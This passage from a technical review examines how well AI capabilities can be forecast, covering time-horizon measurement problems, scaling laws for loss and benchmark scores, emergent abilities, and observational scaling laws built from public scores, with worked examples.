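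Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured this effect on seven models tested with both versions. Plotting new horizons against old ones on logarithmic axes gave a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite changed every horizon by the same factor. At 1.206, two models whose horizons differed tenfold on the old suite would differ about 16-fold on the new one. This slope would by itself shorten a 165-day doubling time to 137 days, which is most of the change METR found. A forecaster who plotted old scores for early models together with new scores for recent ones would see faster progress even if only the test had changed.

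With seven models, the slope is uncertain. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models tested on both versions. The slope also depends on how the scores are expressed. For six models tested on both MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in log-odds but 1.31 in percentages. The best precaution is to run a fixed group of old models on every new version of a test. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

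Costa also checked whether outsiders could relate horizons to training compute. In a selection of 62 important AI systems up to August 2026, 43 had a compute estimate and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both. METR had measured none of the 35 open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate. Seven systems are far too few to separate the effect of compute from that of better data, algorithms or reinforcement learning. Of the 71 main quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's programme, so an error in its tasks or human completion times could affect most of the evidence. Costa's selection isn't a complete census, so these figures apply only to it.

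### Unequal units

Lewis's main objection, more fundamental than noisy data, is that AI has no scale on which each unit is the same amount of capability, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of temperature. One needs such a scale to say that progress is accelerating or that a new model is a big leap.

The spacing between models on the capability index depends on the assumption that benchmark scores follow a logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Measurement is also harder because test designers write new benchmarks to separate the current leading models, so the benchmarks change along with the capabilities they measure.

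Time horizons have real units, but Lewis thinks it absurd to treat them as amounts of capability. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes, up from 293 for Opus 4.5, which was released less than three months earlier. Measured in minutes, that gain was larger than all previous progress in AI. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty, in which case steady gains in ability would appear as exponential growth in horizons. On METR's tasks, each extra six percentage points of total score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

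Doublings of a model's time horizon do not all represent the same gain in capability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of all 228 METR tasks from the results of 26 AI models. Over most of the range, difficulty rose with the time humans take to complete a task, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a curve that allows for this flat stretch gives horizon estimates outside METR's 95% intervals.

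These objections weaken claims about the size of a leap more than forecasts of when models will reach a threshold. Lewis accepts that the scales usually put models in the right order, and that changing the curve alters the details of the index but not its broad shape. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fits the scores as well as the logistic curve does, and the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. Suppose tests show that models become able to carry out some attack at an index of 3.5. Stretching the scale would move the threshold and the trend together, so the predicted date would stay the same.

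The date does change if the forecaster stretches the scale and then fits a new straight line to the points. Past data can help the forecaster choose a scale. METR found that for models released up to March 2025, exponential growth in horizons fitted much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, which curves upward even on a logarithmic scale. But this supports a straight line on a logarithmic scale only over the range METR tested. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than the present maximum of about 30 hours could include another flat stretch, or a steep one. Lewis compares the present situation to the early history of thermometers, when different liquids gave slightly different temperature scales and scientists had to improve instruments and theory together.

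### Judgment and ordinary work

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It addressed the shortage of long tasks and the kind of work METR's tests measured. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. The earlier plot had shown horizons doubling about every four months. As with version 1.1, adding the new results to the old trend requires first checking how the two sets of tasks relate.

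Models did much worse on tasks that needed judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can easily use reinforcement learning where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but not where success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics.

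These results are a reason not to use time horizons on coding tasks to predict when AI will be able to run a research programme. But they don't yet provide a trend to project forward. A model that produces no useful evaluations scores zero, and nobody can tell from that score whether the first useful one is months or years away.

Outside METR's tests, the evidence comes from companies that record how their own staff use AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with internal figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, Naam's benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133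 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam's benchmark figures are METR horizons converted from capability-index scores, not measured directly, and 26.7 hours is well beyond the 16 hours that METR considers reliable. The ratios also depend heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that take people two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, roughly ten times the 80% horizon implied by Naam's ratio.

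Impossible or badly described tasks could produce such a pattern, and Naam lists them among the objections to the comparison. The agent described earlier had a 50% horizon of 150 minutes and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If 15% of the tasks it received were impossible, it would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would fall to about 6 minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall only to about 100. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, it would never quite reach 80% at any length.

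A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. METR's contractors know as little about a project as a new employee. Lewis reports that METR's engineers were about ten times faster than contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's own code. A job that takes a contractor two hours might therefore count as a 12-minute job if a company timed its own engineers. Together with a fivefold effect from impossible tasks, this could fully explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, although neither factor has a published value for OpenAI or Google.

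Still, some of the gap is probably real. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says the company's system can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a short 80% horizon, because it describes performance on suitable tasks, while the horizon averages over everything people give the system.

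If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by about five doublings, or 22 months at 131 days per doubling, and the benchmark trend would still be useful. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If the gap kept growing, the benchmark trend would give the wrong rate of progress as well as the wrong level. But this evidence covers only four months at one company. OpenAI also reports that its researchers are giving agents more complex work as the agents improve, which could hold down the measured horizon even for tasks of the same length.

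The right figure for a safety team to use depends on the threshold. For a threshold about misuse, even the higher benchmark figure may understate the danger, because an attacker can choose tasks that suit the model and retry them. The internal records are closer to the ability that matters when the threshold is about automating a company's research.

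## Predicting a developer's next model from its smaller ones

A developer is better placed than anyone else to forecast its next model, because it can train a series of small models with the design, data and methods it plans to use for the large one, test them all in the same way, and extend the trend. Such forecasts work well for training error and fairly well for some test scores. For abilities that the small models barely have, researchers have so far been able to forecast only a short way beyond the models they tested.

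### The scaling law for training error

Researchers commonly describe how loss falls with compute by

*L* = *E* + *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ

*L* is the loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. At a loss of 2, that probability is typically *e*⁻², or about 14%. *C* is training compute. *E* is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. The remaining term is the loss that more compute can remove. Its size depends on *a*, and *b* sets how quickly it shrinks as compute increases.

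Suppose a developer has trained models with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations and wants to predict the loss of a model trained with 10²⁵. The losses in this example are invented.

| Compute | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.70 | |
| 10²¹ | 2.50 | 0.20 |
| 10²² | 2.34 | 0.16 |
| 10²³ (predicted) | 2.21 | 0.13 |
| 10²⁴ (predicted) | 2.11 | 0.10 |
| 10²⁵ (predicted) | 2.03 | 0.08 |

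Each fall is 80% of the one before, so the developer can fill in the last three rows. If the pattern continued forever, the falls after 10²² would add up to 0.64, which gives an *E* of 1.70. With *C* in units of 10²⁰ operations, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.097.

The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If chance had made the third loss 2.35 instead of 2.34, each fall would be 75% of the one before, raising the prediction for 10²⁵ by 0.06, to 2.09. Developers reduce this problem by training many more than three models.

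Developers also have to train each small model well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. At each size they tried random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they found no usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries only a few combinations will therefore tend to underestimate its smallest models most, which makes the fitted curve too steep and the forecast for the large model too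 optimistic.

Flaws in small experiments have misled developers before. As Lourie and colleagues recount, Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that model size should grow much faster than the amount of data, and several companies then trained large models on too little text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and set the learning rate.

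### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known forecasts of this kind appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company fitted the formula above to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very close, although the report gives no numerical error.

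OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The formula was

−average of ln(pass rate) = *α* × *C*⁻ᵏ

where *α* and *k* are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. OpenAI divided the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. It published the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Four of the other groups came out almost as well, but on the easiest problems GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

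The forecast did not cover the 15 hardest problems. The method works only on problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. It therefore excludes the problems that small models never solve, which are the most interesting ones for a safety team.

The predicted quantity also differs from an ordinary test score because it averages the logarithms of pass rates. If a model passes one problem 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, its average score is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. A forecaster can predict the 30% correctly and still be wrong about the average score.

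OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, its earlier models had done worse as they got larger. Extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed it.

### Predicting scores in two steps

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a different method, which Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta first used the amount of training compute to predict the model's loss on a benchmark's correct answers, then used an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from that loss. Predicting the loss first helps because it can improve smoothly while the score is still no better than guessing.

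The small models were trained with up to 10²² operations, so Meta had to extrapolate loss to 3,800 times as much compute. To relate loss to score, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which was trained with about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. The forecast slightly underestimated the result on ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions. Meta published no error figure and no forecast for any other benchmark. The fine-tuned model scored 96.9% on this test. The S-shaped curve relating loss to score is nearly flat at that level, so even a sizeable error in loss changes the predicted score very little.

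Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, gave the method a broader test. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used it to predict the scores of two much larger models from the open OLMo 2 family on eight benchmarks. The ladder cost less than 1% of the compute of the two targets. For MMLU, the test of general knowledge, the fitted equations were

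loss = 0.45 + 38.07/*N*^0.23 + 100.09/*D*^0.24

score = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + *e*^(−4.83 × (loss − 0.62)))

where *N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. At a very high loss the score settles at 26%, close to what a model would get by guessing among four options. The smaller target had 6.9 billion parameters and about 3.95 trillion tokens, so the predicted loss is 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.75 and the predicted score is 52%. These published coefficients are rounded, and the rounding alone moves the answer by two points or so. The researchers' own prediction was within 0.6 points of the true score.

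The errors on all eight benchmarks, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | 7-billion model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The worst result came on ARC Challenge, the one benchmark that Meta had chosen to show. One developer's success in predicting a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that another developer can predict it. Accuracy also depends on the intermediate quantity. When Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on ordinary web text instead of the loss on correct answers, the ARC Challenge errors fell to 0.9 and 2.5 points, but the HellaSwag errors rose to 3.7 and 4.7. A forecaster has to choose between the two losses before knowing which will work.

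One partial remedy is to check, before the large run, how much the results on each task fluctuate, and to trust the steadier tasks more. The researchers measured the loss at the last ten checkpoints, or saved copies, of their largest small model. Tasks where the loss varied more tended to have larger errors in converting loss into a score, with a correlation of 0.82. The ladder also needs enough compute. When the researchers used only 0.1% of the target's compute instead of about 3%, the error on MMLU grew roughly tenfold. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the full ladder used 0.45% of the target's compute. Its predictions were still within three points on three of the less noisy benchmarks, though errors were larger overall.

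The method assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities. According to research that Lourie and colleagues cite, this holds across different sizes, designs and training settings as long as the pre-training data stay the same. But developers often improve their data between generations, so the old relation between loss and score may no longer apply.

### Predicting pass rates

Multiple-choice tests require a model only to recognise an answer. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied mathematics problems for which the model had to write out a solution. They used the formula

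−ln(*P*) = *E* + *A* × *C*⁻ᵇ

where *P* is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. *E*, *A* and *b* take different values for different numbers of attempts. With one attempt, *b* was about 0.12, and with 10,000 it was about 0.38, so success improved more steeply with compute when the model could retry.

The researchers then ran a backtest on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to models that used less compute, predicted the one that used the most, and varied the minimum compute gap between them. For 1 or 100 attempts per problem, forecasts were useful when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, it needed about a thirtieth. When all the models in the fit were below these thresholds, the errors grew and the fitted constants became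 unstable.

Within that range, the error in −ln(*P*) for 1 or 100 attempts was around 10%. An error of that size puts the prediction between 47% and 54% if the true pass rate is 50%, and between 3.7% and 6.7% if the true rate is 5%.

The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, so a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years. A developer's previous large model should therefore be close enough in compute to help predict its next one, but it will usually have used different data and methods. The backtest covered one model family, Pythia, trained with a single recipe, and used 128 problems from each of two tests. The largest Pythia model used less than a thousandth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

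The fitted constants can also be misleading outside that family. For one attempt per problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, *E* came out at about 2, which would cap the pass rate at *e*⁻², or about 14%, regardless of compute. Llama 3.1 405B, after fine-tuning and with worked examples in the prompt, scored 96.8%. The "irreducible" error came from Pythia's training recipe and the researchers' prompting method, so a safety team that treated it as a permanent limit would have badly underestimated what other models could do.

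Schaeffer and colleagues tried two other versions of the law. The first treated model size and data separately. It fitted the models trained with less compute more closely but did not predict the target model much better. The second used the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution. Its constants stayed stable even when the fit included only models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its predictions were about as accurate as those of the other versions. To use it before training, a developer would also have to predict the probability that the new model will assign to the reference solutions.

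### Sudden gains and the scoring rule

On some tasks, models score at chance level or zero over a wide range of sizes and then improve rapidly. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. If all existing models still score at chance or zero, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many such jumps come from the scoring rule, not from sudden changes in the models. The earlier example of a ten-step task in which every step must be right shows how this can happen. Such a jump can still be predictable, for example if −ln of the success rate on each step halves whenever compute grows tenfold.

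| Compute | Success on one step | Success on all ten | −ln of ten-step success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 45% | 0.03% | 8 |
| 10× | 67% | 1.8% | 4 |
| 100× | 82% | 14% | 2 |
| 1,000× | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 10,000× | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the first model would almost certainly solve none, the second would solve one or two, and the next three would solve about 14, 37 and 61. But the last column halves from one model to the next, so a forecaster who measured the first two success rates accurately could have predicted the other three.

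Forecasters should therefore work with the logarithm of the success rate for such tasks, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, raise two objections to taking the argument further. First, people often care about success on the whole task, however smoothly its parts improve. An exploit that fails at the ninth step is useless to an attacker. Second, some jumps remain under a smooth scoring rule. When the researchers scored models on MMLU and CommonsenseQA by the probability each model gave to the correct answer, they still found a flat stretch followed by a rise.

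The ladder experiments contain another example. Bhagia and colleagues mostly scored models by comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts. When they instead listed the options and asked for a letter, small models performed at chance. The 7-billion-parameter model began to improve rapidly on every benchmark at once, about 70,000 steps into training. It had probably learned to answer by letter, a real change that could not be predicted from the smaller models. To predict its final MMLU score in this format, the researchers had to use checkpoints from the first half of its training run. Their prediction was within 0.3 points, but a developer who has to wait that long for a forecast loses much of the warning time.

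The ten-step example also assumes that all steps improve at the same rate. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proved that if each step follows the scaling law but at its own rate, progress on the whole task slows relative to the law. The easy steps improve first, and the hardest ones then limit further progress. Suppose the easy and hard steps each contribute 4 to the last column for the first model. With each tenfold increase in compute, the easy steps' contribution falls to a quarter of its previous value, while the hard steps' contribution falls only to 80%. The column's values for the four models are then 8, 4.2, 2.8 and 2.1. Someone who extrapolated from the first two values would predict 31% success for the fourth model, but the true figure would be 12%.

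That error is on the cautious side, but forecasts also sometimes predict too little ability. Hu and colleagues studied eight tasks in which models must follow unusual patterns given in the prompt. On five of them, success grew faster than the scaling law allows. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, so the researchers could not determine the shape of the curve. Multi-step tasks can't explain this acceleration. The researchers suggest that a model may contain several internal mechanisms for the same task, and that a mechanism too weak to matter in small models improves faster and takes over in large ones. Their curve for two such mechanisms fits the data, but they call their check of this explanation superficial. If this explanation is right, a forecaster who sees only the slower-improving mechanism will predict too little ability and falsely reassure a safety team.

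### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice tests can be erratic even though the tests have no ten-step chains. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the cause using five model families and twelve benchmarks. They started with the probability a model gives to the correct answer and followed each calculation that leads to the final score. At each stage, they measured how closely the result on individual questions tracked compute.

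On ARC Challenge, the correlation between compute and the logarithm of the correct answer's probability was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When the researchers divided this probability by the total probability of all the listed options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only 40% of questions. Scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is harder to predict because it also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 60% evenly, giving each wrong option 20%, but incorrectly if it puts all 60% on one wrong option. The right answer's probability is the same in both cases, so forecasting it doesn't show whether the model will answer correctly. These errors don't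 cancel over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability a model gives each wrong option on each question, although these probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude at any given probability for the right answer. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler version, replacing the loss on the correct answer with a loss that takes all the options into account. The new loss predicted scores better but was itself harder to predict from model size and data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the prediction error on MMLU rose from 0.6 to 9.0 points. Small changes in the new loss could also correspond to large changes in score. On PIQA, a test with two options per question, a model went from guessing to 83% correct as the loss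 fell from 0.69 to 0.65.

### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

The accurate forecast of average error over 17 tasks came from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, by Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024). They proposed a law relating loss to a model's average performance, and left the prediction of single tasks to future work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) separately examined each of the 46 tasks in that study's data. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly along the expected curve. On the other 28, performance fell as loss improved, rose and fell, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

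The two results are compatible because irregularities in single tasks can disappear in an average. The 39% figure describes the shape of past curves in one study of fairly small models, not the chance that a forecast will succeed. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might become regular with better measurement or larger models, and a smooth curve can still bend beyond the last data point. None of the 46 tasks required the model to write out a solution, so the figure is also of little use for predicting performance on coding or mathematics problems like those in OpenAI's forecasts.

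Lourie and colleagues also compared results on ten of the tasks with those from another research group. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in the other's, possibly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because they covered too narrow a range of loss. The choice of text for measuring loss could also change which of two training datasets appeared better. A developer therefore has to confirm the curve in its own set-up rather than rely on another team's finding that a task is predictable.

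### Abilities below the detection limit

A model that scores zero on a test may still succeed occasionally. In the ten-step example, the smallest model succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues developed a method called PassUntil to measure such rates. The model keeps attempting a problem until it has succeeded once or twice, or has made about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is successes divided by attempts, so two successes in 50,000 attempts give a rate of 0.004%.

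Researchers trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the success rates of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, they predicted 5.987% and the true rate was 5.990%, the most accurate of four published results. In a second series of models trained on different data, the predictions were off by about 3% of the true value for HumanEval, 2% for questions about dates, and 19% for guessing film titles from emoji.

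PassUntil can detect tiny success rates, but its forecast was tested only a short way beyond the fitted models. The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and the target had only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. PassUntil also needs an automatic way to check answers, and it works badly on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements. Measuring tiny success rates can still be valuable without a forecast, because an attacker may need only one success in 3,000 attempts.

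Snell and colleagues instead used fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model begins to show an ability at a higher loss than an ordinary one, so the ability appears in weaker models. The more examples the researchers used, the earlier it appeared. They described this shift by

*E*(*n*) = *c* + *k* × (ln *n*)ᵅ

where *E*(*n*) is the loss at which performance starts to rise after fine-tuning on *n* examples, and *c*, *k* and *α* are fitted constants. To predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, they reduced *n* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

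Suppose performance starts to rise at a loss of 2.3 with 6,400 examples, 2.2 with 1,600 and 2.1 with 400. Each fourfold cut in examples lowers that loss by 0.1. Three more cuts would lower it to 1.8, with about six examples. The developer can then use the scaling law for loss to estimate how much compute a model needs to reach that loss.

The researchers tested this on four benchmarks, using checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They predicted the starting point to within 0.1 units of loss on all four. In the best cases, they did so using models with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. Larger models already had these abilities, so the researchers knew there was a starting point to find, which a developer would not know for a new ability. The estimates also had a fairly long tail of later possible dates.

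The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another approach, proposed by Zhang and colleagues. Researchers look for easier tasks on which small models' results correlate with later success on a hard task. Zhang and colleagues found that emergent abilities were harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

The table compares how far each forecast extrapolated, measured as the target model's compute divided by that of the largest model used in the fit.

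| Forecast | Reach in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss on code | at least 10,000× | Very close |
| Llama 3.1 405B, ARC Challenge | 3,800× for loss, about 50× for score | Slight underestimate |
| GPT-4, coding pass rates | at least 1,000× | Close, except on the easiest group |
| Model ladder, eight benchmarks | about 80× and 200× | Average error of 4 points |
| Pythia, mathematics pass rates | about 100× | Error of about 10% in −ln(pass rate) |
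| Fine-tuning, four benchmarks | up to 4× | Starting point within 0.1 units of loss |
| PassUntil, three tasks | about 2.6× | Errors from 0.05% to 19% of the true rate |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a forecast that reaches 2.6 times the compute looks about seven months ahead, and one that reaches four times looks about ten months ahead. That could be enough time to prepare some safeguards, but only if the developer runs the test on its newest model straight away and keeps the same training recipe.

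### Dangerous abilities and reinforcement learning

None of the forecasts in the table concerned a dangerous ability. The targets were loss, school science, general knowledge, common sense, short programs and mathematics problems. Snell and colleagues name deception, biological risk and malicious software as reasons for their research, but the closest they came to forecasting any of these was a case study on APPS, a difficult coding benchmark.

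A developer could use PassUntil for parts of cybersecurity, because a program can check whether an exploit works. It would be much harder to use for biological weapons, where nobody can safely test thousands of answers. Fine-tuning needs worked examples of the dangerous task and produces a model that is better at it, so a developer would have to protect both the examples and the model.

The forecasts also stop at the end of pre-training. This mattered less in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored about the same on average on multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning, and the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted needs data from the first half of a run to predict the rest. To forecast a finished model from smaller ones, a developer would need to predict the pre-trained model, the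 effect of reinforcement learning on it, and the effect on abilities that reinforcement learning did not target.

Small models can be a poor guide to how later training stages will affect large ones. Meta tried adding the training problems from two mathematics benchmarks near the end of pre-training. This improved its 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible, probably because it could already solve such problems without the extra training.

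## Predicting models across developers from public scores

Outsiders can't train a series of small models with a company's secret recipe, but researchers have looked for patterns in the public benchmark scores of hundreds of models from many developers. Developers differ too much in efficiency for researchers to simply plot these scores against training compute, so several groups have replaced compute with a measure of general capability calculated from the scores themselves.

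### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 open models on common tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer built with similar methods, mostly at several sizes. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the combination that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component was roughly an average of all the tests and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more components, which put extra weight on reasoning and programming, raised this to about 97%.

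Within each family, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. In simplified form, with only one component, the method consists of two equations:

*S* = *θ* × log(*C*) + *ν*

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*βS* + *α*)))

*S* is a model's general capability and *C* is its training compute. The constants *θ* and *ν* describe how efficiently a model family turns compute into capability, so they vary by family. The constants *β* and *α* describe the test to be predicted and are the same for every family, so a forecaster can put models from different developers on one curve.

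Suppose a forecaster wants to predict a model's score on a difficult test from the scores of two weaker models. In this invented example, the weaker models have an *S* of 0.5 and 1.0 and scored 12% and 27%. The log-odds of those scores are −2 and −1, so each half-unit of *S* adds 1 to the log-odds. If the stronger model's results on ordinary benchmarks give it an *S* of 2.0, its predicted log-odds on the difficult test are +1, which is a score of 73%. The method doesn't require the models' training compute, so it also works for closed models such as GPT-4.

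The forecaster can still express the result in units of compute by choosing one model family as a reference. If *S* = log₁₀(*C*) − 22 in that family, an *S* of 2.0 corresponds to 10²⁴ operations. A model from another developer that reached 2.0 with a third of that compute would have a recipe three times as efficient. Ruan and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 family as their reference.

The researchers usually tested the method by fitting it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicting the scores of the other 30. The targets included four tasks known for sudden gains, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that, because too many of the 47 models could already do them. Using models that scored only slightly better than chance, they could often predict where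 scores would start rising sharply, and they did much better than with compute alone. A model family with five sizes may have only one or two models in the steep part of the curve, so the rise looks like a jump, but dozens of models from different families fill in the gaps. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

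They also used weaker models' results to predict GPT-4's performance on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in sequence. Programming scores had a large weight in these predictions. The forecasts were accurate, but the researchers held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other, which is too few models to show how often such forecasts would fail.

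The method requires little testing. Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same curves for two prompting techniques from 12 well-chosen models as from all 47. But the method predicts a model's score on one test from its scores on others, so the model must already exist. Such a prediction can be useful when a safety test is slow or expensive to run. To forecast how next year's models will score, an outsider also has to predict their general capability.

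### Averages and single tasks

In an earlier study, Owen (2024) fitted benchmark scores directly to compute, pooling public models from different families despite their different efficiencies. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, cite the study as finding that aggregate performance was fairly predictable but performance on single tasks was not. Developers' forecasts of their own models show the same difference.

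A model's average score across many tasks is easier to forecast than its score on one task, because errors on different tasks partly cancel. Suppose forecasts for single tasks are typically off by 20 points. If the errors on 25 tasks are independent, the forecast for their average will typically be off by 20/√25 = 4 points. In practice the errors are partly shared, because a model with unusually good training data will beat the forecast on many tasks at once. With a correlation of 0.1 between tasks, the typical error of the average is 7.4 points, and even an unlimited number of tasks would only reduce it to 6.3. Averaging is of little use to a safety team that is concerned with one particular ability, such as writing exploits.

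### From release date to agent scores

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Each method started from either training compute or release date, and predicted the score either directly or through an intermediate measure, which was the first principal component or an Elo rating. Elo ratings come from chess. For language models, people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time.

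The researchers tested the six routes on 38 models from a public leaderboard, fitting each route to earlier models and scoring its predictions for later ones. The route from release date to Elo rating to benchmark score was competitive, and they chose it for their forecasts of leading models. To use invented numbers again, suppose the best models gain 100 Elo points a year, and each 100 points adds 1.5 to the log-odds of success on some benchmark. A score of 30% today would then become 66% in a year, or 80% if the best models gained 150 points instead.

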